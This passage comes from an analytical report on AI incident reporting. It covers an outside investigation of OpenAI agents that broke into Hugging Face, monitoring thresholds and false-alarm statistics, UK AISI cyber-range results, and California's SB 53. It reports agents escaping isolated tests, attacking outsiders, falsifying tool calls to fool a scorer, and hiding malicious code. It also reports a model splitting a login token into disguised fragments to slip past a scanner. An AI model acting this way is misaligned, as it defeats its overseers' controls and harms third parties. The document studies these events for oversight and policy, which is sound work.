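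In Anthropic's case, too, the earliest breach could have gone unpublished for three months or more. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the company disclosed the breaches on July 30 and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research while its investigation was still under way. The three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth around $400,000 by their estimate. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board. To check how complete the set of transcripts was, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They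 concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

The researchers had to persist to get that coverage. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this sample in their drafts, and OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit. They write that the additional visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have had to rely on OpenAI's selection.

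OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering events from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the message boards in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. It also excluded whether the behavior belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model would most want to know whether the behavior is likely to recur, and the researchers had no mandate to answer that. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that an investigation broad enough to cover root causes could take weeks or months.

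The researchers could not question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They also had no direct access to the company's infrastructure and had to request data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The researchers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their findings.

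The researchers' most unusual limitation was that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Most transcripts were too long for three people to read in the time available, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The analysis agents made mistakes, and one overlooked a large amount of data for some time before anyone noticed. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

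The basic counts are probably accurate because they come from a large and fairly complete record, but the accounts of what individual agents were trying to do deserve more caution.

### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the necessary records into three groups. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, including instructions, reasoning and actions, with times and identifiers. System documentation covers the exact model version and what the developer changed between versions. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and any errors it returned.

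Much of this material is private, so they separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer should keep and hand to an investigator on request. A report might include a redacted log, the model version and a description of the tools. The developer would keep the complete logs, and would keep them longer if the agent handles money or can access people's accounts. As of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days would be too short even in the simple case of the invoice agent, where the authority might not hear about the rented server until day thirty-four.

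*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), by Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, proposes a more detailed list. It is based on the professional judgment of 23 experts from universities and industry, all co-authors, rather than on a survey, and the paper does not test it on actual investigations. The paper mainly covers agents that an attacker has compromised, but it suggests that its way of describing an agent could also serve for cases like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the agent itself overstepped.

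They would add several records to the earlier framework:

- what the agent read from and wrote to its memory;
- whose identity and permissions it used for each tool call, and who had delegated the task;
- how much autonomy it was designed to have, and how much it actually exercised;
- the messages it exchanged with other agents.

They also want these records stored so that nobody, including the agent, can alter them unnoticed.

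In the Hugging Face case, many of OpenAI's workloads used the same credential for the package server, so the credential alone could not identify which agent had taken an action. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them. They could check their method against only 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some transcripts were also missing activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset and wiped it.

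Hugging Face, by contrast, had to reconstruct the conduct of an agent it did not run. It eventually recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). They came from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a separate environment for running programs, according to a passage from the company's timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Another victim might not be able to recover such logs, particularly if the agent has deleted them or left them with a provider that won't share them.

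Keeping more records creates risks because logs can contain personal data and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately cause an incident to make a company disclose confidential information in its report. This is another reason to keep the full evidence separate from what the company publishes. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how far back the records should go. A month of records would not have been enough for OpenAI, because the first file its agents are known to have written to the package server dates from April 20, three months before the company connected the agents to the break-in.

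## How much evidence should set off a trigger

A threshold specifies how much must have happened, and how sure reviewers must be that it did, before a duty begins. Setting one in advance answers the kind of question that OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide for themselves on June 27, when they let the ExploitGym run continue.

### Four kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is a single confirmed occurrence. If reviewers verify that an agent copied itself to an outside machine, the duty starts, however many other sessions (single runs of an agent on one task) went well. This threshold makes sense for acts that are serious and hard to explain innocently, such as self-replication and intrusion.

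A rate threshold starts the duty when events exceed a stated share of sessions, such as one in 100,000. It is better suited to minor acts that happen fairly often. Used alone, it allows too many events in popular products. An agent that runs 10 million sessions a month could have 100 events a month without exceeding that rate, so the threshold also needs a limit on the absolute number.

The other two types are based on patterns. A cluster threshold combines small events that have a common cause, and a baseline threshold is crossed when the usual level of some behavior changes.

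The EU's rules for financial firms already put numbers on the first three. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and other financial firms must report major computer incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines an incident as major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of six criteria:

- it affects more than 10 percent of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients (similar limits apply to transactions and to other financial firms);
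- it lasts more than 24 hours, or causes more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function;
- it has an impact in two or more EU countries;
- it costs the firm more than €100,000;
- it damages the firm's reputation, for which media coverage is enough;
- it causes data losses that harm the firm's business or its ability to comply with regulation.

The double limit on clients, 10 percent or 100,000, handles the problem with rates. In a firm with 2,000 clients, an incident that affects 201 of them exceeds the 10 percent limit. In a bank with 5 million clients, 10 percent would be 500,000 people, so the 100,000 limit applies first.

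A successful, malicious and unauthorized entry into the firm's systems is major without a second criterion if it may lead to data losses. The European Commission explains that an intrusion can have serious consequences even if its impact is not immediately known. The same reasoning supports a single-occurrence threshold for intrusions by AI agents, but the word "malicious" would be hard to apply. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, and it is debatable whether that counts as malice.

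DORA also treats recurring small incidents as one major incident if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria above. Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the rule exempts the smallest firms.

The first two conditions fit the events at OpenAI well. Staff there noticed the agents' message board twice, about a month apart. If two such sightings had counted as a cluster, the second would have created a duty, whatever the on-call staff thought of that run. That rule would have worked only if somebody had recorded the first sighting where the responders could find it.

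The third condition is less suitable for agents. Suppose the invoice agent rents its $90-a-month server at each of fifty firms. The total is $4,500 a month, far below €100,000, but the seller plainly has a defect to investigate. Each firm sees only its own server, so the seller would have to be the one required to look for the pattern.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of escalation criteria to ten AI incidents and found that assessing incidents one at a time misses harm that accumulates. One case was the Grok image generator, which at its peak produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour. The total harm was severe, even though any single image might have been rated as moderate harm. They point out that SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together, and that the EU AI Act mentions harm spreading at scale but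 doesn't specify how to detect it.

### Tolerances and baselines

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. A trigger set off by its mere presence would never switch off, and people would soon ignore it.

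Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they monitor the losses and escalate when these exceed a preset limit, called a tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose similar tolerance-based monitoring for AI, in three steps. Companies would first agree on categories, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things. They would then measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, someone would set the tolerances, which could cover a sudden spike, a sustained rise, or a fixed limit for a particular harm.

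For agents, a trigger based on counts is most obviously useful for the many blocked attempts that are too minor to report individually. An operator that logs 200 of them in a normal month should expect the count to vary by about 14 either way (the square root of 200, if the attempts are independent). A month with 400 would be a clear departure from the baseline, even if every attempt failed. The operator would also have to divide the count by the number of sessions, because a busier month produces more attempts.

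Baselines work poorly for rare events. If an agent evades its monitor once a month on average, three or more evasions will occur by chance in about one month out of twelve. Raising the trigger from three evasions to four cuts false alarms to about one every four years. But if the true rate doubled to two a month, the trigger would go off in only about one month out of seven. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few recorded AI incidents for reliable baselines, and that developers would probably have to pool their data.

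A baseline can also creep upward. If each month's tolerance depends on the month before, a slow increase never exceeds it. Comparing against the earliest run would have been more likely to reveal the rise in cheating over OpenAI's training runs than comparing against the latest.

### What it means when a monitor finds nothing

All four thresholds depend on what the monitor detects. Let p be the true rate of the behavior per session and s the monitor's sensitivity, the share of real events it catches. The chance that a session contains the behavior and the monitor catches it is ps, so the chance of no detection in that session is 1 − ps. If sessions are independent, the chance of no detection in n sessions is (1 − ps)^n, which gives:

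chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

If a behavior occurs once in a million sessions and a monitor catches 90 percent of cases, the chance of detecting it at least once is about 9 percent in 100,000 sessions, 59 percent in a million and over 99.9 percent in 10 million. The monitor would therefore probably miss the behavior in a small trial but almost certainly detect it in a large deployment.

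The same formula shows how much comfort to take from a clean record. Suppose that reviewers fully observe n sessions and find no events. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

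After 10,000 clean sessions, the true event rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 events in a deployment of 10 million sessions. If the monitor catches only a share s of events, the upper bound after n clean sessions rises from 3/n to 3/(ns), so a monitor that catches half of them doubles the bound. That share also varies with what the agent does. A monitor that reads transcripts may catch nearly every careless agent but very few that falsify their tool calls, and a clean record would then be weak evidence about agents that falsify them.

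### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor also raises alarms over innocent sessions. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent sessions that it flags. Real alerts make up ps of all sessions and false ones f(1 − p), so:

share of alerts that are real = ps / (ps + f(1 − p))

In an illustrative case, an agent runs 10 million sessions, and one in a million contains self-replication. The monitor has 90 percent sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so it catches nine of the ten real events. It also flags about 10,000 of the other sessions, which means only about one alert in 1,100 is real.

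A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, because even perfect sensitivity would add only one real alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would still leave about 1,000 alerts, of which nine would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a million innocent sessions.

The usual remedy is a second review of everything the monitor flags. Suppose each later stage confirms 90 percent of the real events it receives and 1 percent of the false alarms.

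| Stage | Alerts remaining | Real events among them | Share real | Real events missed so far, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% | 1 |
| After a second stage | about 108 | 8.1 | 7.5% | 1.9 |
| After a third stage | about 8 | 7.3 | 88% | 2.7 |

The second stage removes 99 percent of the false alarms but nearly doubles the number of missed events. Reviewing 10,000 alerts at five minutes each also takes more than 800 hours, or a month's work for five people. Using a language model as the reviewer reduces that work, but the figures for false alarms and missed events hold only if the two stages make independent mistakes. Two models that read the same misleading transcript may well make the same mistake, and so may a person who reads only the first model's summary.

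These figures suggest using different thresholds for different responses. One unreviewed alert is enough to pause a session, since a mistaken pause delays the work by a few minutes. A report to an authority should wait for confirmation, but confirmation should have a fixed deadline so that an alert can't sit in a queue for weeks while the agent keeps working.

OpenAI uses an arrangement like the first of these for an internal model that works alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused access to the model after it got around several restrictions. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner did not detect the whole token. Because each step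 could look acceptable by itself, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews whole sessions. It can pause a session and alerts the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

The values of p, s and f in the formulas depend on what counts as one unit. A monitor that judges single commands may have a low false-alarm rate per command and still flag a large share of sessions, since one session can contain thousands of commands. It also can't catch an evasion that is visible only across a sequence of commands.

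To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. A reviewer who judged attempts rather than effects might have rated it higher. A replay tests only for misbehavior that someone has already found, so the monitor could catch a smaller share of new kinds.

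OpenAI does not say how many sessions the monitor has reviewed, how often it paused them or how many of the pauses were mistaken, so an outsider can't calculate what share of alerts were real. The company says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were common enough to be a nuisance. A regulator setting thresholds for this kind of monitoring would need those three numbers and the severity of each confirmed event.

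### The 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must solve a security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%). One of these actions was the attempt, described earlier, to push malicious code into an open-source project using invented identities.

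Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent. Wilson's method, a standard way of finding an interval for a proportion, uses the observed share q, the number of runs n and the constant z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The resulting interval is about 4.5 to 14.4 percent, but it wrongly assumes that the runs were independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. If this dependence halved the effective number of runs, the interval would widen to about 3.6 to 17.8 percent.

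The average also hides a large difference between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run. By subtraction, the behavior appeared in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 percent (interval about 11 to 35 percent). It appeared in 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, or 3 percent (interval about 0.5 to 14.5 percent). The other five models took no such actions in a total of 44 runs, but by the 3/n rule their combined rate could still be almost 7 percent.

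Whether a count threshold is met depends on the unit counted. The same activity could count as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident, which is how AISI's security team treated it. A rule that requires "five events" can't be applied consistently until it defines an event.

None of these percentages is a deployment rate. The rate across a whole deployment is a weighted average:

deployment rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

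Each w is the share of sessions of one kind, and each r is the rate of the behavior in those sessions. AISI measured r for an unusual kind of session, in which it had switched off the safeguards, allowed internet access, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope, but other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. The public cannot buy the models in that configuration, so its w in ordinary use is close to zero.

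Most of these conditions probably made misbehavior more likely. The rate could still exceed 8 percent in other settings, because a customer's agent may hold real passwords and payment cards that the test agents lacked. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behavior is in other contexts.

A single-occurrence threshold needs no such estimate. One confirmed attempt to slip malicious code to an outsider would have set off the trigger. AISI applied roughly this rule to itself. When its staff found the malicious code submission, they declared an incident, and all runs had stopped within an hour of the first alert.

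### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

A developer would like to know the rate before release, when it has perhaps a few thousand test results and expects billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to get more information out of tests in which nothing went wrong. They run each query many times, or calculate directly how likely the model is to give a certain answer. The result is the query's elicitation probability, the chance that this query produces the behavior. Since the probability differs between queries, the earlier formula for at least one event becomes:

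1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high these will go in a larger sample. It converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives an estimated score for the riskiest query in a much larger sample. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 1.8 for the riskiest query in 100,000, a probability of nearly 2 percent. Under these assumptions, a developer that has not seen the behavior in 1,000 queries should still expect to see it after release.

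Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the truth. Their forecast probabilities for power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model moving its own weights elsewhere) were off by 0.05 on average. For these three behaviors, however, the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues caution that its answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended work. They also assumed that the test queries came from the same source as the later ones.

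Later work has made it possible to estimate individual probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Without this method, 500 harmless answers from the unaltered model would only show that the probability of a harmful one is below about 6 in 1,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an agent's customers usually lack.

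Angell and colleagues also show that a single try can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when tried once on each. After 10,000 tries per request, it had answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict what users will encounter.

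The forecasts are less accurate when real use contains something the tests lacked. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen for its large error.

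A forecast of rare failures can be wrong for two reasons. The highest scores may rise faster than a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of input. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. A forecast can't account for a kind of input missing from the test if the common inputs carry little information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its common failures predict its rare ones. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by 14 in a simple grid world with traps. The same may not hold for an agent that has a terminal and a month of work to do.

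The most realistic test compares forecasts with what happened after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers 60 pairs of a misbehavior category and a model release, across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which categories are common and which are rare. A harder test is whether the simulation predicts the actual rate better than the previous model's rate does. It did so in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of more than 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed by less.

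A baseline threshold is supposed to catch large changes, but a new model has no record to compare against on the day of its release. A regulator could use the rate from simulations as a provisional baseline and replace it as real sessions accumulate. For behavior as rare as self-replication, the provisional rate would be little better than a guess, so a single confirmed case should be enough to set off the trigger.

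## What American law requires developers to report

American law can require developers to report a single confirmed event, but usually only after someone has been hurt. Three states, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), require the developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents." All three define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI.

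SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's law follows on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed its law in 2026 and became the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

Under SB 53, any of the following is a critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
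- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

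The threshold for property damage is therefore very high. On the natural reading, an agent that escaped its developer and stole $900 million without injuring anyone would fall outside the first three categories. If it had also broken one person's arm, its developer would have had to file a report.

### Who must report, and by when

The reporting duty in SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It applies even if the model is not on the market, so a developer must also report incidents involving a model that only its own staff use.

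California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California also requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53's 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and loss of control qualifies only once it has caused death or bodily injury. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and starts changing the settings on a hospital's drug pumps. Unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes, the 24-hour duty would not begin until a patient was injured.

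California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from a developer whose annual revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeds $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The maximum fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this fine.

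The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a report could leave unanswered in the Hugging Face case, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how long detection took, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and what safeguards it would add before restarting the tests.

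The public might never see a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law. The emergency office may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 1, 2027, the office must also publish an annual summary with anonymized and aggregated information. Members of the public can report incidents too, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file its own report. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

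Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These assessments should cover the risk that a model gets around its overseers. A developer might mention a near miss in a summary, but the law does not require it to. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to assess risk less rigorously when a duty depends on the assessment and the law sets no minimum for it.

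### Testing the deception category on the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could have made it reportable. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July 2026 that the intrusion might meet some of that category's conditions, but that it was far from clear it met all of them. They wrote before Wijk and colleagues published their study of the agents' transcripts, which provides better evidence on deception.

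The conditions apply only to frontier models. Arnold and Llerena call both models involved frontier models, but the legal test is the number of operations used in training. Epoch AI estimates that the older GPT-5 falls below California's threshold, so OpenAI's own count for the two newer models would matter.

**Deceptive techniques.** Arnold and Llerena observed that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks, and that public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The transcripts later showed that some agents had falsified tool calls. SB 53 applies to a model that "uses" deceptive techniques and does not state that the deception must work, so it applies even if these small trials fooled nobody.

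**Against the developer.** In one of the clearest deceptions, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, which could mislead Hugging Face but not OpenAI. The falsified tool calls are more relevant because the agents meant them for the automatic scorer in OpenAI's own test. A lawyer could argue that deceiving a company's software is deceiving the company. The opposing lawyer could point out that in the reasoning Wijk and colleagues read, the agents never discussed deceiving people.

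**To subvert controls or monitoring.** The agents got past OpenAI's controls, since they reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. But they did it by exploiting a flaw in the package server, which isn't obviously deceptive. The falsified tool calls were deceptive, but the agents didn't need them to get out. OpenAI could argue that the deception and the escape were separate acts, and that the law applies only if the agents used deception to escape. The state could answer that transcripts are a form of monitoring, so faking them is enough.

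A different OpenAI incident fits this part of the definition much better. An internal model split a login token into disguised fragments so that a scanner would not recognize it, and this disguise was how it got past the control.

The law's deception category covers only behavior that occurs **outside an evaluation designed to elicit it**. The intrusion began in an evaluation, ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met because, as far as they know, nobody designed the test to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. No other category has this exemption. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the law more loosely, as covering certain incidents that happen "outside of an evaluation", which would exempt the whole intrusion.

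Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to satisfy. They argue that better cyber skills make an agent's actions potentially more serious, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this incident was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. A reasonable counterargument is that the condition concerns what the incident shows about future risk, so small losses do not settle it. Hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack and gained administrator access within a day, which is some evidence of what similar agents could do to a bank or a power company. SB 53 does not define how large an increase in risk is "material", so a developer can defend either answer.

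The event must meet all five conditions. If a lawyer gave each condition an independent 70 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be 17 percent (0.7^5). Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or shows increased risk until someone investigates. A report is supposed to supply that information, so it makes little sense to require the information before the duty to report begins.

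### The view of California's officials

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, which reported the statement, does not say which condition he thought the attack failed to meet. Wijk and colleagues published their findings sixteen days later, so he cannot have taken the falsified tool calls into account. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

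Snow's statement is an agency's opinion and does not bind a court. But it comes from the office that receives the reports, so a developer that hears it has little reason to file one in a similar case. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the breaches Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or a May incident in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

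A duty to report the intrusion would not have informed the public any sooner. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day, two weeks before a fifteen-day deadline would have expired. But OpenAI staff had noticed an earlier warning sign, the agents' message board, around May 26. If that had been a reportable incident, the report would have been due by June 10, a month before the break-in. If the definition of a reportable incident had covered what responders found on June 27, a report would have been due on July 12, the day after the break-in began. New York's 72-hour limit would have required that report by June 30, before the break-in.

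### How harm became part of the definition

Earlier bills used definitions much closer to a pre-harm trigger. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to report AI safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted autonomously without a user's request. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, used nearly the same language. Neither version required injury or deception, but both required the event to show an increased risk of critical harm. The invoice agent acted without a request when it rented its server, but a $90 rental hardly shows such a risk.

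Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so under this language it would not have mattered whether they deceived OpenAI, though the risk would still have been open to debate. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but its wording probably would have made the case for reporting stronger.

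Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened the expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53. An early version of SB 53 required developers to report to the attorney general and set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature later lowered the threshold to more than 50, slightly broadening the law.

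Most of the other changes narrowed the bill. The committee's final analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists amendments made to address opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of critical safety incident to those "that actually result in harm". Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

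The public description of the bill did not make these limits clear. A press release on the California State Senate website gives "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers must report. Someone who read only the press release would reasonably expect the Hugging Face intrusion to count. The final version of New York's RAISE Act replaced its original definition with California's.

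The change is hard to reconcile with one of the law's main purposes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that later policy can be based on it. Near misses provide such evidence without anyone being harmed, but the amended definition excludes most of them.

### Whether California has changed the law since

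On August 22, 2026, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

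This would be broader than current law in one respect, because "could" covers failed attempts. But the quoted proposal is for monitoring and does not mention reports to the state. The definition also protects only third parties, so it would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not the message board or the takeover of OpenAI's own package server, the events that might have served as a warning.

Diario TI describes the request as a change of emphasis, which seems fairer than Engadget's description of it as a reversal. Engadget writes that OpenAI opposed "the bill" in 2024, but the bill OpenAI's leaders opposed that year was SB 1047. SB 53 did not exist until January 2025, and Diario TI found no documented formal opposition to it.

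By the end of November 2026, California had not changed its reporting rules. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, and Newsom presented it two days later. Its recommendations include broader reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of fifteen days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes, and legislators could not propose new bills until they returned on December 7.

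SB 53's incident rules are only partly "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", the phrase Newsom's office has used to defend the law. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. That review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so legislators would have to take up any change to it themselves.

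### The federal position

No federal statute generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behavior by their models. CNA explained in September 2026 that other laws may apply, depending on who was harmed and how. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All fifty states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

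None of these rules is aimed at an agent's behavior itself. When OpenAI's agents started using a message board in May, the incident exposed no personal data, and OpenAI had no public shareholders to inform. CNA concludes that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behavior it discovers in testing.

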